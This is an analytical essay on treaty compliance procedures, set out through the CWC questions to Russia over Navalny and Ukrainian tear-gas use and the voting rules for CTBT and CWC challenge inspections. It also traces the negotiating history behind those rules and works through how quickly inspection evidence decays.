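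The 45 governments had not asked whether the Russian state was responsible. That gave Russia a chance to disown the attackers by investigating them, but an investigation would have meant conceding that a Novichok attack had happened on its territory. The offer cannot have looked very sincere either, since the United States and Britain had already said publicly that Russia was behind the poisoning. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. That October, Germany was still demanding substantial answers to the 2021 questions in its *Verbal Note No. 36/2024* (2024).

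### Tear gas in Ukraine

The next group of governments to use the procedure against Russia asked a blunter question. On 2 May 2023, the evening news on Russia's First Channel had shown Russian forces dropping tear gas from drones to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their positions. The CWC allows police to use tear gas as a riot control agent but bans it as a method of warfare. Soldiers who leave a trench to escape the gas become easy targets for other weapons.

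Germany raised the broadcast in the OPCW's council that July and got no answer. On 9 October, Germany and six other governments formally asked Russia whether its forces had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine, and how it explained the broadcast. Two days later, Russia's foreign ministry called the request a provocation. Russia formally replied on 18 October, within the ten-day limit.

Germany (2023) told the other members that most of the reply accused Ukraine of plotting provocations with toxic chemicals. Russia addressed the broadcast only at the end. It said that its troops had been using smoke grenades and incendiary ammunition, which were both legal, and that the tear gas grenade shown on screen had been captured from the Ukrainians. It also asked Germany for information about the incidents, although Germany was not fighting in the war and had none of its own.

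Russian sources soon made this explanation harder to believe. In December 2023 a Telegram channel of Russia's 810th marine brigade described dropping K-51 tear gas grenades on Ukrainian positions as a tactic that had worked. The channel deleted the post after foreign media noticed it, then posted that the troops were only using what police use on demonstrators. Germany (2024) asked the council in March 2024 to help clarify the matter. In July, Germany's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2024), this time on behalf of 12 governments, set out the broadcast, the Telegram posts and footage from a Russian war correspondent.

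The council had stronger tools, including the expert group and the special session. Russia had taken its own counter-questions to the council, but Chalmers and Wingo found that neither Russia nor Germany had asked for a special session by May 2024. That October, FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained that the OPCW had taken no further action on the questions. The think tank urged Ukraine to ask the OPCW's staff to collect samples instead.

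Ukraine made more progress by inviting experts than its supporters had made by asking questions. The OPCW (2024) reported in November that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a Ukrainian trench and in the soil beside it. By the following autumn, three visits had confirmed CS in grenades, according to *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (Korczynski, 2025).

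These findings identified the chemical but not who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine sent all members its own investigation of an attack on 20 September 2024, which concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a border-guard post. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls this the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The OPCW gave technical help and judged that Ukraine had handled the evidence to OPCW standards. But it has not itself said who carried out the attacks, as Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) points out.

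Russia rejects the findings. Its envoy claimed that the Ukrainian report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Two months earlier, the Russian state outlet Vesti quoted him questioning the honesty of the OPCW's experts and reported his remark that the secretariat had still not named a culprit. Germany wants the secretariat to name one. In July, Vesti also reported Russia's claim that Ukraine had twice used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, earlier in 2026. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, cites Dutch and German intelligence that Russia has used the same chemical.

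On 25 November 2026, more than three years after the two questions, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that they want the OPCW's mechanisms to identify the perpetrators. By then Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases. Russia did suffer a political setback that month, when it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, but members may have been responding to the invasion as a whole rather than to these accusations.

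Asking Russia for an explanation did not legally prevent stronger action, because any member could have demanded a challenge inspection at any time. But it may have made it easier for governments to put off deciding whether to demand one. The 2023 reply and Russia's March 2026 reply to five European governments both met the deadline, but a deadline cannot ensure that a reply is truthful.

### How a hostile government can use the procedure

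In both the Navalny and tear gas cases, Russia answered questions with questions. These counter-questions changed the subject and made each exchange look like a quarrel between two sides that both had something to explain, though they raised no clear doubt about whether Germany or the others were complying. Asking them took Russia almost no effort. The governments that received them could either reply, which would prolong the exchange, or refuse and look evasive. In a direct exchange, a state can keep asking questions indefinitely, and it can ask for secrets that it knows the other side will not hand over.

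Too much evidence can be as harmful as too little. None of the three treaties limits what a government may submit in support of a question. A small foreign ministry that receives hundreds of pages of scanned documents, some of them illegible, cannot authenticate them all. Chalmers and Wingo warn that such a ministry may accept forgeries or start to doubt genuine documents. Either outcome helps a government that wants to cause confusion.

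A formal question also gives the accuser an audience. Cuba and Russia could put their charges to more than 80 governments without first showing that they had any substance. The CTBT's council can penalise a frivolous or abusive inspection request but not a frivolous or abusive question, so a government that mainly wants publicity can ask a question without requesting an inspection and risk no penalty.

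Neutral technical findings may help an accuser win support from other governments. Chalmers and Wingo point out that 45 governments joined the questions about Navalny, where the OPCW had identified the poison, while only seven put the first questions about tear gas, before the OPCW had analysed any samples. That number later grew to 34, after laboratories had confirmed CS, which fits the pattern. But these are only two cases, and the outcry over Navalny also had other causes. The findings also brought in supporters without getting better answers from Russia. A CTBT accuser would usually have the advantage of starting with shared monitoring data, though the Lop Nur signal shows how little such data can reveal about a very small event.

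### The record of private inquiries

Private questions seem to have worked better. Britain told a CWC review conference in May 2003 that it had spent the treaty's first six years asking other members about gaps and oddities in their declarations, the reports each state must file on its chemical activities. It had kept all these inquiries informal and confidential, and had not formally invoked Article IX. It usually received written answers and often held follow-up talks. Some governments corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit the site in question. In other cases Britain accepted that it could never be completely sure, because records of past activities no longer existed.

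This is encouraging, but it is Britain's own account, and it includes no figures or country names. The comparison with the public cases is also unfair, because a state can correct a form that left out a facility without much embarrassment, but it cannot resolve the poisoning of a dissident so easily. Governments also tend to go public when private talks have failed or seem unlikely to work. Much of the difference in results therefore probably comes from the kind of dispute rather than from the privacy.

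Each of the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up a commission where officials could raise doubts about compliance. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, find that these commissions settled many technical questions, but that success in serious disputes depended on whether both sides wanted a settlement. In 1983 the United States used one of them to challenge a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose location broke a treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow at first claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It later admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The two governments never resolved a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile.

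Private inquiries alone have also failed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 on reciprocal visits to settle questions about the Soviet germ weapons programme. The visits produced evidence of past violations, but the arrangement had broken down by 1995 amid unanswered questions and Russian counter-charges. The United States and Britain may have held back because they had other business with Russia that mattered more to them. When an inquiry is private, the accuser can drop a well-founded charge for unrelated reasons, and other members may never learn that it existed. Britain also avoided the formal procedure in 2018, when it asked Russia through diplomatic channels about the Novichok attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal. Russia denied having any such weapons and complained that Britain should have used Article IX.

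Even so, asking privately first makes sense in most cases. It lets an innocent state produce its records, lets a state embarrassed by a minor breach correct it, and denies publicity to a state that wants to use the dispute for propaganda. If the reply contains nothing the accuser can check, the accuser loses little by going on to the next step after 48 hours.

The CTBT offers less scope for this than the CWC, because it requires no regular declarations that could contain small errors, and a suspected nuclear explosion is never a minor matter. Chalmers and Wingo suggest using private talks earlier, when a government sees signs that another is preparing a test. American diplomats did this with India in 1995 and 1996, and India held back, though it tested in 1998.

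## Requiring a vote to start an inspection: the nuclear test ban

An accuser that still has doubts after hearing the suspected state's explanation can ask the CTBT's Executive Council for an on-site inspection. Inspectors go only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within four days. This vote can stop even a determined accuser, while data filters and diplomatic questions can at most discourage one.

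### From the request to the vote

FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, the US government's commentary on the treaty's protocol, lists what a government must include in a request for an inspection. The government must estimate where, when and how deep the suspicious event occurred, with margins of error, and say whether it was probably underground, underwater, in the air or in space. It must name the state it wants inspected, provide all the data it relies on, and report how that state responded when asked about the event, or explain why it did not ask. It must also mark the search area on a map. The area must be continuous, cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres in any direction.

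That last limit would have caused trouble over the Lop Nur tremors of June 2020. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two tremors are almost 60 kilometres apart, so no single search area could have included both. The United States could not have had two areas searched at once, because no member has to accept simultaneous inspections. And since the coordinates are well over 100 kilometres from the test site, it would have had to choose between searching where the network located the tremors and searching the test site, where it suspected a bomb. Requiring a precise location is a good defence against vague charges, but it makes it hard to bring a case based on a weak signal, which may be all that a small test produces.

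Timing starts when the council receives the request. The deadlines below come from the treaty text, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), and from *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), a guide by the CTBTO's legal staff.

| Time since the request | What must have happened |
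|---|---|
| 2 hours | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The Director-General sends it to the accused state |
| 24 hours | The Director-General checks that it is complete and sends it to all members |
| 72 to 78 hours | The accused state replies, within 72 hours of being asked |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors arrive at an entry point in the accused state |
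| 7½ days | The accused state gets them to the search area |
| 9 days | The search begins |

The Director-General checks only whether the request is complete, and cannot reject it for weak evidence. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the accuser fill the gap, but the 96 hours still run from the original request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American analysis. An incomplete request therefore leaves council members less time to read the evidence.

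The accused state cannot prevent a vote by stalling, because the council can vote without its reply. The negotiators set a 72-hour deadline for the reply so that the council would have it before voting. But a reply that arrives at the deadline leaves members only 18 to 24 hours to study it, which is very little time for a foreign ministry without seismologists.

The staff start preparing the inspection as soon as the request is complete, without waiting for the vote. If the vote fails, they stop, and the council takes no further action on that request. The rule does not cover a second request based on better evidence, so an accuser could presumably try again.

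### Later votes

Once the council has approved an inspection, no further vote is needed to continue it. The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop it.

| Decision | If too few members vote | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | No inspection | 30 in favour |
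| Continue after the progress report | The inspection continues | 26 against continuing |
| Drill for samples | No drilling | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | The inspection ends | 26 in favour |
| End the inspection early, on the inspectors' advice | The inspection ends | 34 against ending it |

To prevent an inspection, the accused state needs 22 members not to vote yes. To stop one after the progress report, it needs 26 members to vote publicly against letting the inspectors finish. A government that abstains to stay out of the dispute therefore helps the accused state in the first vote but the inspectors in the second.

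The progress report also marks a change in what inspectors may do. In the first 25 days they can fly over the area, photograph it, measure radioactivity, take samples and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they can also use more intrusive methods, such as ground-penetrating radar and seismic surveys that send signals into the rock. Using the less intrusive methods first limits the harm to an innocent state, because the council can call off a fruitless search before the more intrusive work begins.

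Drilling needs its own approval, which takes 26 votes. Drilling matters a great deal in a hard case, where the radioactive proof may still be deep underground. An accuser that won the vote to start the inspection with exactly 30 supporters can lose up to four of them and still get permission to drill without finding new support.

The rule on ending an inspection early protects the accused state. If the inspectors advise stopping, the accuser needs 34 votes to keep them there, so even with many allies it could not easily prolong a search that the inspectors think is pointless.

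### Counting to 30

An absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the inspection. So does a member's owing two years' contributions, because the treaty suspends its right to vote.

The 30 votes may be even harder to get when the accuser and the accused have seats on the council. The treaty lets both take part in the council's discussion "without voting", which, read plainly, means that neither can vote even if it has a seat. On that reading, if both have seats, the accuser needs 30 votes from the other 49 members, and 20 members can block the inspection by not supporting it.

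The American analysis does not settle whether this reading is correct. It explains the paragraph as a way to give governments outside the council a hearing, and says they get no vote. It does not discuss an accuser or an accused state that already has a seat. The plain reading is probably right, because another paragraph, about meetings on unsatisfactory explanations, mentions states "that are not members of the Executive Council", and this one does not.

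Whether the accuser can vote on its own request changes the count by only one vote. If it could, it would need 29 of the other 49 members to support the request, and 21 could block it. Whether the accused state can vote makes no difference, since not voting has the same effect as voting against.

Six regions share the seats. Suppose the United States accuses China, both have seats but cannot vote, and Russia also has a seat and sides with China. The two results below are invented, but neither seems far-fetched.

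| Region | Seats | Yes votes if the request passes | Yes votes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **51** | **30** | **27** |

The request fails in the last column because two African governments and one Latin American government abstain instead of voting yes. If 14 members abstain in all, the request fails even with 27 votes in favour and only eight against.

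Governments also tend to abstain when great powers accuse each other, as ten Security Council members did over Russia's laboratory charges in 2022. A better-supported charge would presumably win more votes. But a small state that trades with both sides has good reasons to abstain whatever the evidence, and under this rule abstaining helps the accused.

Counting only the votes cast would remove this bias while keeping the vote. If the treaty required three-fifths of those, the request with 27 votes to eight would pass easily. But a handful of governments could then send inspectors while everyone else abstained, so the rule would also need a minimum number of yes votes, perhaps 20.

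### How the negotiators arrived at 30

The treaty's negotiators met in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996 and left the inspection vote almost to the end. The best account is *Unfinished Business* (2009) by Rebecca Johnson, who reported on the talks for a group of British research organisations. It describes governments that wanted inspectors to reach the evidence in time but also wanted to keep spies out.

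The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive quickly. Britain thought an inspection should go ahead automatically once the organisation's staff judged the evidence sufficient. The United States proposed a two-stage inspection, with a short first stage that would start unless the council stopped it and a longer, more intrusive second stage.

China, India and Pakistan wanted inspections to be a last resort that needed the support of two-thirds or even three-quarters of the council. China also wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. It favored two stages but wanted a separate two-thirds vote on each. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) notes that this rather undermined the American purpose.

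The two sides did not follow the usual alliances. Russia agreed with Washington on most technical questions but wanted to require a two-thirds vote within seven days to start an inspection. Israel had stayed close to American positions for most of the talks, but it also wanted a two-thirds vote because it feared that hostile neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. Iran proposed that, in the first stage, three-quarters of the council would have to vote to stop an inspection, as long as the request relied only on the international monitoring network.

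Iran's condition reflected a dispute over intelligence that drove much of the argument about votes. The United States insisted that an accuser should be able to use its own intelligence. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude such intelligence, and both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. That winter, newspapers published new accusations based on American intelligence: that India and Pakistan were preparing nuclear tests, that China was selling Pakistan parts for enriching uranium, and that Russia might have set off a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya. All four governments denied the accusations, though India did test in 1998.

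Several governments proposed compromises. Russia would accept foreign seismic data and similar evidence, but not intercepted communications or reports from human sources, which it considered espionage. South Africa suggested that an accuser give its raw data to the organisation's staff for assessment. France proposed that a request supported by data from the international network go ahead unless the council blocked it, while a request based only on national intelligence would need the council's approval.

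The French proposal deserved more attention than it got. A vote to guard against invented evidence is less necessary when a request relies on the network's data, which every member can check, than when it relies on another state's satellite images or intercepts, which members usually cannot check. But the proposal would not have helped with the smallest tests, which the network may not record well enough to support a request. Washington's charge about June 2020 relies on a signal at one station and on unpublished intelligence, so it would probably have needed a vote even under the French plan.

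The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, insisted that states be allowed to use intelligence to support a request for an inspection. He told the other delegations that neither the US intelligence agencies nor the Senate would accept a treaty without this provision. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, eventually allowed any relevant technical information that a state had obtained in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". Delegates understood this phrase to exclude spying.

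The voting rule was now the main remaining way to reassure China. Ramaker's draft of 28 May 1996 required a simple majority of the council, or 26 votes. The Americans said they could accept this. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not, and argued that an inspection was a matter of substance, on which the council normally needs two-thirds, or 34 votes. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept three-fifths if China would accept the use of national intelligence. The United States refused, and when Ramaker proposed a simple majority again in June, Sha warned that China would not sign.

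According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), China had counted the likely votes on the council and concluded that 30 was the lowest threshold that would keep the United States and its allies from approving any request they liked, regardless of the evidence. The two regions that contain most American allies together have 17 seats. If the United States won all 17, it would have needed nine more votes under Ramaker's draft. With a threshold of 30, it would need 13 more, and some would have to come from governments with no particular reason to please it.

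China and the United States settled the matter between themselves in the last weeks of the talks. China had wanted a two-thirds majority and the United States a simple majority. Both moved, and the text of 14 August required "at least 30 affirmative votes". People often call this three-fifths, but three-fifths of the 51 members is 30.6, so the threshold is slightly lower. The new voting rule was the only substantive change to the June text. India, whose own proposals Ramaker had refused to reopen, was furious that China could get an amendment, and it blocked the treaty in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three.

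China and the United States settled on 30 votes because both could accept that number. China wanted protection from American intelligence and American alliances, and the United States wanted China's signature. The number was not based on any estimate of how often accusations are false or how much a missed test would matter. That does not make it a bad rule, but a designer of another treaty has no reason to copy the number, especially if members would rely on evidence that all of them can check.

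The treaty partly kept the American idea of a two-stage inspection. The United States had wanted an inspection to be easy to start and possibly harder to continue, but the treaty made it hard to start. Once begun, an inspection is easy to continue, although drilling and extra time still need approval.

### How fast the evidence fades

The council's four days use up some of the time in which inspectors could still find xenon and other short-lived evidence. The share of a radioactive gas that remains after *t* days is

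share = 0.5^(t / half-life)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so about 59% of it remains after four days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock, has a half-life of 35 days, so about 92% remains. Xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours, so almost none is left by the time the council votes.

An accuser is unlikely to file its request on the day of the explosion, however. Suppose that it waits two days for the data centre's reviewed bulletin, the target once the treaty is in force, and gives the suspected state 48 hours to explain. If every later step then takes as long as the treaty allows, the gases decay like this:

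| Days since the explosion | Stage | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The accuser files its request | 59% | 92% |
| 8 | The council votes | 34% | 85% |
| 13 | The search begins | 18% | 77% |
| 33 | The progress report is due | 1% | 52% |
| 68 | The normal 60 days end | 0.01% | 26% |

These figures cover only radioactive decay. The gas also has to reach the surface, and the Acronym Institute notes that even skilfully conducted underground tests may leak unpredictably. Inspectors may arrive before any gas has surfaced, or after the xenon has become too weak to measure. Argon-37 remains measurable for much longer.

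Aftershocks help inspectors narrow down where in a large area the explosion happened. After an earthquake, the rate of aftershocks is roughly inversely proportional to the time since the main shock, a rule of thumb called Omori's law. If small explosions behave similarly, aftershocks on day 13 would be about a third as frequent as on day 4. A group of experts advising the negotiators in 1994 thought inspectors would have about a month to detect both the xenon and the aftershocks. They also warned that a violator with enough time could remove roads, debris and drilling waste. Other traces last longer, including craters, collapsed cavities, changes in groundwater and radioactivity trapped below the surface.

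The vote probably causes little of the loss. The inspectors have six days to arrive, and the staff pack and make travel arrangements while the council deliberates. If getting people and equipment to a remote desert takes most of those six days, abolishing the vote would save little time. Delay was a major objection to an approval vote in the 1996 debate, and the objection would have been sound under China's three-week plan. Under the final timetable, the greater danger is that the council rejects the request. The evidence would then continue to decay while the accuser looked for more support. If the accuser made a second request eight days after the first, the xenon signal would be about a third as strong.

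Pakistan's delegation questioned whether speed mattered so much, arguing that a well-hidden test might release hardly any gas and cause negligible aftershocks. That may be true if the violator is both careful and lucky. But violators cannot be certain in advance that the rock will contain the gas, and the chance that inspectors will arrive in time to detect a leak is part of what deters them.

### What the field exercises have tested

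The only evidence on whether inspectors could meet these deadlines comes from rehearsals. The CTBTO has held three large ones, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. The CTBTO had originally planned the third for 2025.

A smaller exercise in Hungary in the summer of 2024 focused on the period after the progress report, when inspectors may use the more intrusive methods. *OSI Build-Up Exercise 2024* (Summers, 2025) reports that more than 150 people from 37 states took part over three weeks. They searched 382 square kilometres of moderately mountainous country. According to the CTBTO's account, the inspectors in the scenario asked for more time and got it.

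The Namibian exercise ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 and came much closer to the size of a real inspection. Teams searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites the organisers had planted, according to *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026). That is nearly the largest area the treaty allows. The exercise cost 150 million Namibian dollars, or very roughly nine million US dollars.

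Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers sent about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. A real inspection could not use sea freight, because the team would have to reach any country in the world within six days of a request. The exercise is therefore a fair test of whether inspectors can find things on site, but a weaker test of whether they can arrive on time. About 250 people were in Namibia, including evaluators and support staff. A real team would be smaller, because the treaty caps it at 40 people unless it is drilling.

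Exercises are also of little use for learning about the vote, because organisers cannot easily reproduce the pressure that Beijing or Washington would put on an undecided government during those four days.

### Whether the bar is too high

In October 1999 the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, by 51 votes to 48. Senators argued mostly about whether the American stockpile would stay reliable without testing and whether small tests could be detected. Opponents also attacked the inspection rule, because a government that had caught another cheating would have to persuade 29 or 30 others before it could send inspectors. Ledogar had insisted on allowing the use of national intelligence largely because he expected the Senate to demand it, and the 30-vote rule was part of what he accepted in return.

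The critics have a good point that requiring 30 votes sets a high bar. Tabassi and colleagues, who worked for the CTBTO and had reason to defend the treaty, call it "a very high threshold to achieve". The rule is also most likely to block an inspection where one would be most useful. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 20 of the network's stations detected it, although the network was only about 60% complete. A council would probably approve an inspection after a signal like that, but hardly anyone would need an inspection to know what had happened. In a case like Lop Nur, where experts disagree about a faint signal, an inspection could settle the question, but 30 governments are much less likely to agree that the evidence justifies one.

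The critics' related worry that the United States might not have a seat on the council is weaker. The treaty does not guarantee it one by name, but at least a third of each region's seats must go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities, monitoring stations, expertise or financial contributions. It is hard to imagine North America and Western Europe filling those seats without the United States. A seat would also be less useful to the United States when it requests an inspection itself, since on the plain reading of the rule an accuser cannot vote on its own request.

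The vote protects the United States too. Russia complained during the negotiations that the network monitored the Russian test site more closely than the American one in Nevada, and the US government still sets off chemical explosives underground for research. If Russia or China asked to inspect the Nevada site after such a blast, the United States would need only 22 council members to withhold support to block the request, or 20 if it and the accuser both had seats and could not vote. It could almost certainly find that many among its allies. Senators worried about foreign inspectors near American weapons laboratories should see some value in a rule that makes inspections hard to start.

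Supporters of the treaty can also point out that most delegations in Geneva wanted inspections to be rare, but likely enough to make a violator hesitate. A violator cannot know how clear the signal will be or who will hold council seats that year. Even if a request for an inspection fails, every member hears about it and sees the evidence. An accuser that loses with 27 votes in favour and eight against has still shown that most of the council took the charge seriously.

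This reply works better for large tests than for small ones. A state that plans a test of several kilotons has to expect a clear signal and a council that would be embarrassed to refuse an inspection. But if the test is only 50 tonnes, in a muffling cavity, a state with powerful friends can reasonably expect an ambiguous signal and many abstentions. Senators in 1999 also had to consider that rejecting the treaty meant having no right to request inspections at all.

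## Requiring a vote to stop an inspection: the chemical weapons ban

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents find 31 council members who want to stop it within 12 hours. The test ban puts the burden on the accuser instead, who must find 30 council members in favor of an inspection.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the best picture of how one would run comes from an invented case that 28 experts from eight countries worked through over three days in Washington in May 2002. Tucker (2002) published the scenario and a summary of the discussion in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In the scenario, the United States accuses a fictional state called D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons at Chamberlain, a state-owned industrial complex. The US evidence is a doctor's account of a talk with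 a worker, an intercepted phone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night.

### From the request to the end of the inspection

The accuser sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must name the state to be inspected and the entry point, describe the size and type of the site, explain the concern with supporting information, and name an observer. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks only that it is complete. Preparations start as soon as it is.

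The limits below come from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and from the part of its verification annex titled *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Step | Treaty limit | Invented case, July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| The council and Director-General receive the request | | Monday, 7:45 |
| The council's chance to stop the inspection ends | 12 hours after the request | Monday, 19:45 |
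| The accused state learns the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | Tuesday, 4:00 |
| The first inspectors reach the entry point | As soon as possible | Tuesday, 17:00 |
| The team reaches the site's perimeter | 36 hours after arrival | Thursday, 2:00 |
| Inspectors get inside | 108 hours after arrival | Sunday, 5:00 |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it begins, unless the host agrees to more | Wednesday, 17:00 |

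In the hypothetical case, almost six days pass between the request and the inspectors' entry. The vote adds no delay, because the staff prepare while the council deliberates. About three-quarters of the time passes because the accused state uses its full 108 hours.

Those 108 hours consist of up to 36 for bringing the team to the site and up to 72 for negotiating the perimeter. The host may propose a larger perimeter than the accuser requested, which keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings at first but gives them more ground to search later. If they cannot agree, the host's perimeter becomes final, but the host must still let inspectors into the area the accuser named. Including the minimum 12 hours' notice, an accused state has up to 120 hours (five days) to prepare.

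A guilty state could use those days to remove evidence. The host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, but according to Tucker, the OPCW considered this safeguard worthless. The inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. Cleaning equipment is harder than removing files. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006), the Kyoto law professor Masahiko Asada cites expert opinion that traces of a chemical agent would survive even thorough cleaning of the vessels used to make it. The delay may therefore matter less than whether inspectors can get to the right vessel.

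The timetable also lets the accuser withhold the exact location until just before the 12 hours' notice begins, so the council may have to vote without knowing it. In the invented case, Washington sends the location about eight hours after the council's deadline. Withholding the location makes leaks less damaging, but a council member who suspects that the accuser really wants to see inside a missile laboratory can judge only by the site's size and type.

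### Counting to 31

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, which is three-quarters of the council's 41 members, rounded up. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision, but the threshold stays at 31.

| Who has a council seat | Members who can vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members who can save it by not voting to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 41 | 31 | 11 |
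| One of the two | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

If the accusing and accused states both have seats on the council, nine other members can defeat a motion to stop the inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The OPCW gives the Western group ten seats. If the United States holds one of them and accuses a council member from another region, the other nine Western members are enough to defeat the motion.

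In the invented case, the United States has a seat on the council and D.I.R.E. does not, so ten members can keep the council from stopping the inspection. The scenario uses the real council of 2002, which included exactly ten US treaty allies from Europe, Canada and East Asia, so their support alone would have been enough.

A 2016 vote on Syria shows how hard it is to stop an inspection. *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* (Caves and Carus, 2022) reports that the council ordered inspections of certain Syrian sites by 28 votes to four, with nine abstentions. Ordinary decisions of substance need two-thirds of the council, which is also 28 votes. A coalition just large enough to order inspections over the opposition of Russia, China and Iran would have been three votes short of the 31 needed to stop one.

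The deadline makes it even harder to block an inspection. The imaginary council meets at 13:00, which leaves it less than seven hours to decide. Peru and Japan both have seats, and it is then six in the morning in Lima and eight in the evening in Tokyo. Many delegates worked from Brussels and would have had to travel to The Hague, and each would have needed instructions from home. If 35 of the 39 eligible members think a request is abusive, but five of them miss the meeting or don't receive instructions in time, the inspection goes ahead.

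The workshop's participants judged it "extremely unlikely, albeit not impossible" that an inspection would be blocked. Their exercise did not test this, because the scenario stated that the opponents lacked the votes, and no one from Russia, China, Iran or India took part. But the conclusion follows from the voting arithmetic and would be much the same with different participants.

The wording of the rule also favours the accuser. Asada points out that members would discuss whether the request is frivolous or abusive, and a block would be hard to defend without a persuasive case that it is. The treaty requires only a "concern" and sets no standard of proof, so honest mistakes and most careless accusations should pass. The vote can stop little except requests so absurd that even the accuser's allies would attend and vote against them.

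### Protecting secrets inside the gate

Because a government cannot rely on a vote to keep inspectors out, the CWC protects its secrets through managed access, in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see and do inside the site. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for substances on the treaty's lists. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a share of the buildings or rooms at random and inspect only those. In exceptional cases, it can let just one inspector into a sensitive area.

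The host may hide sensitive items from inspectors, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that they are unrelated to the alleged violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspection team may not include citizens of either state in the dispute, and it may not keep irrelevant material. The accuser's observer is a bigger risk to secrets because he or she reports to a rival government. The host can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

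These rules make a weak vote easier to accept. A vote to stop an inspection protects a secret by keeping inspectors away from the whole site, including any chemical weapons there. Managed access lets the host cover the secret and show the rest, and other governments do not have to guess the accuser's motives within 12 hours.

British officials had tried this on their own sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the workshop that some form of access was possible at even the most sensitive building if the staff prepared carefully. He was describing a government that wanted the inspections to succeed, but a host with something to hide can use the same techniques to waste the inspectors' time.

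In the invented case, D.I.R.E. lets inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. If one room held evidence, they would have a one in three chance of seeing it, rising to 57% if two rooms did and 74% if three did, assuming that nobody had moved it. The inspectors notice what looks like a high-security area, but the host refuses to show it because its rooms were not among the five. Several participants said the team should have insisted on walking through the whole building with the doors open before choosing. They thought random choice worked better for sites such as a row of identical bunkers.

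Restrictions on chemical analysis can be just as damaging. At the strictest setting, the software shows only whether the sample contains any chemical on the treaty's most restricted list, without identifying it, and the chemist cannot be sure that the machine is working. Agents missing from the treaty's lists do not show up. In 2002 that would have included the Novichok nerve agents, which members added only after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England. The OPCW's staff also thought a team could analyse no more than about seven samples on site.

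Some states have kept further protections. The annex requires "the greatest degree of access" but lets a host take account of its constitution, so inspectors in the United States may need a search warrant. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The CWC contains no such right, and Asada concludes that a refusal on this ground would break the treaty.

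### From "anywhere, anytime" to the 1992 text

In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented an early American draft in Geneva that became known for proposing inspections "anywhere, anytime". The Soviet Union, which had long resisted intrusive inspections, objected. But in August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

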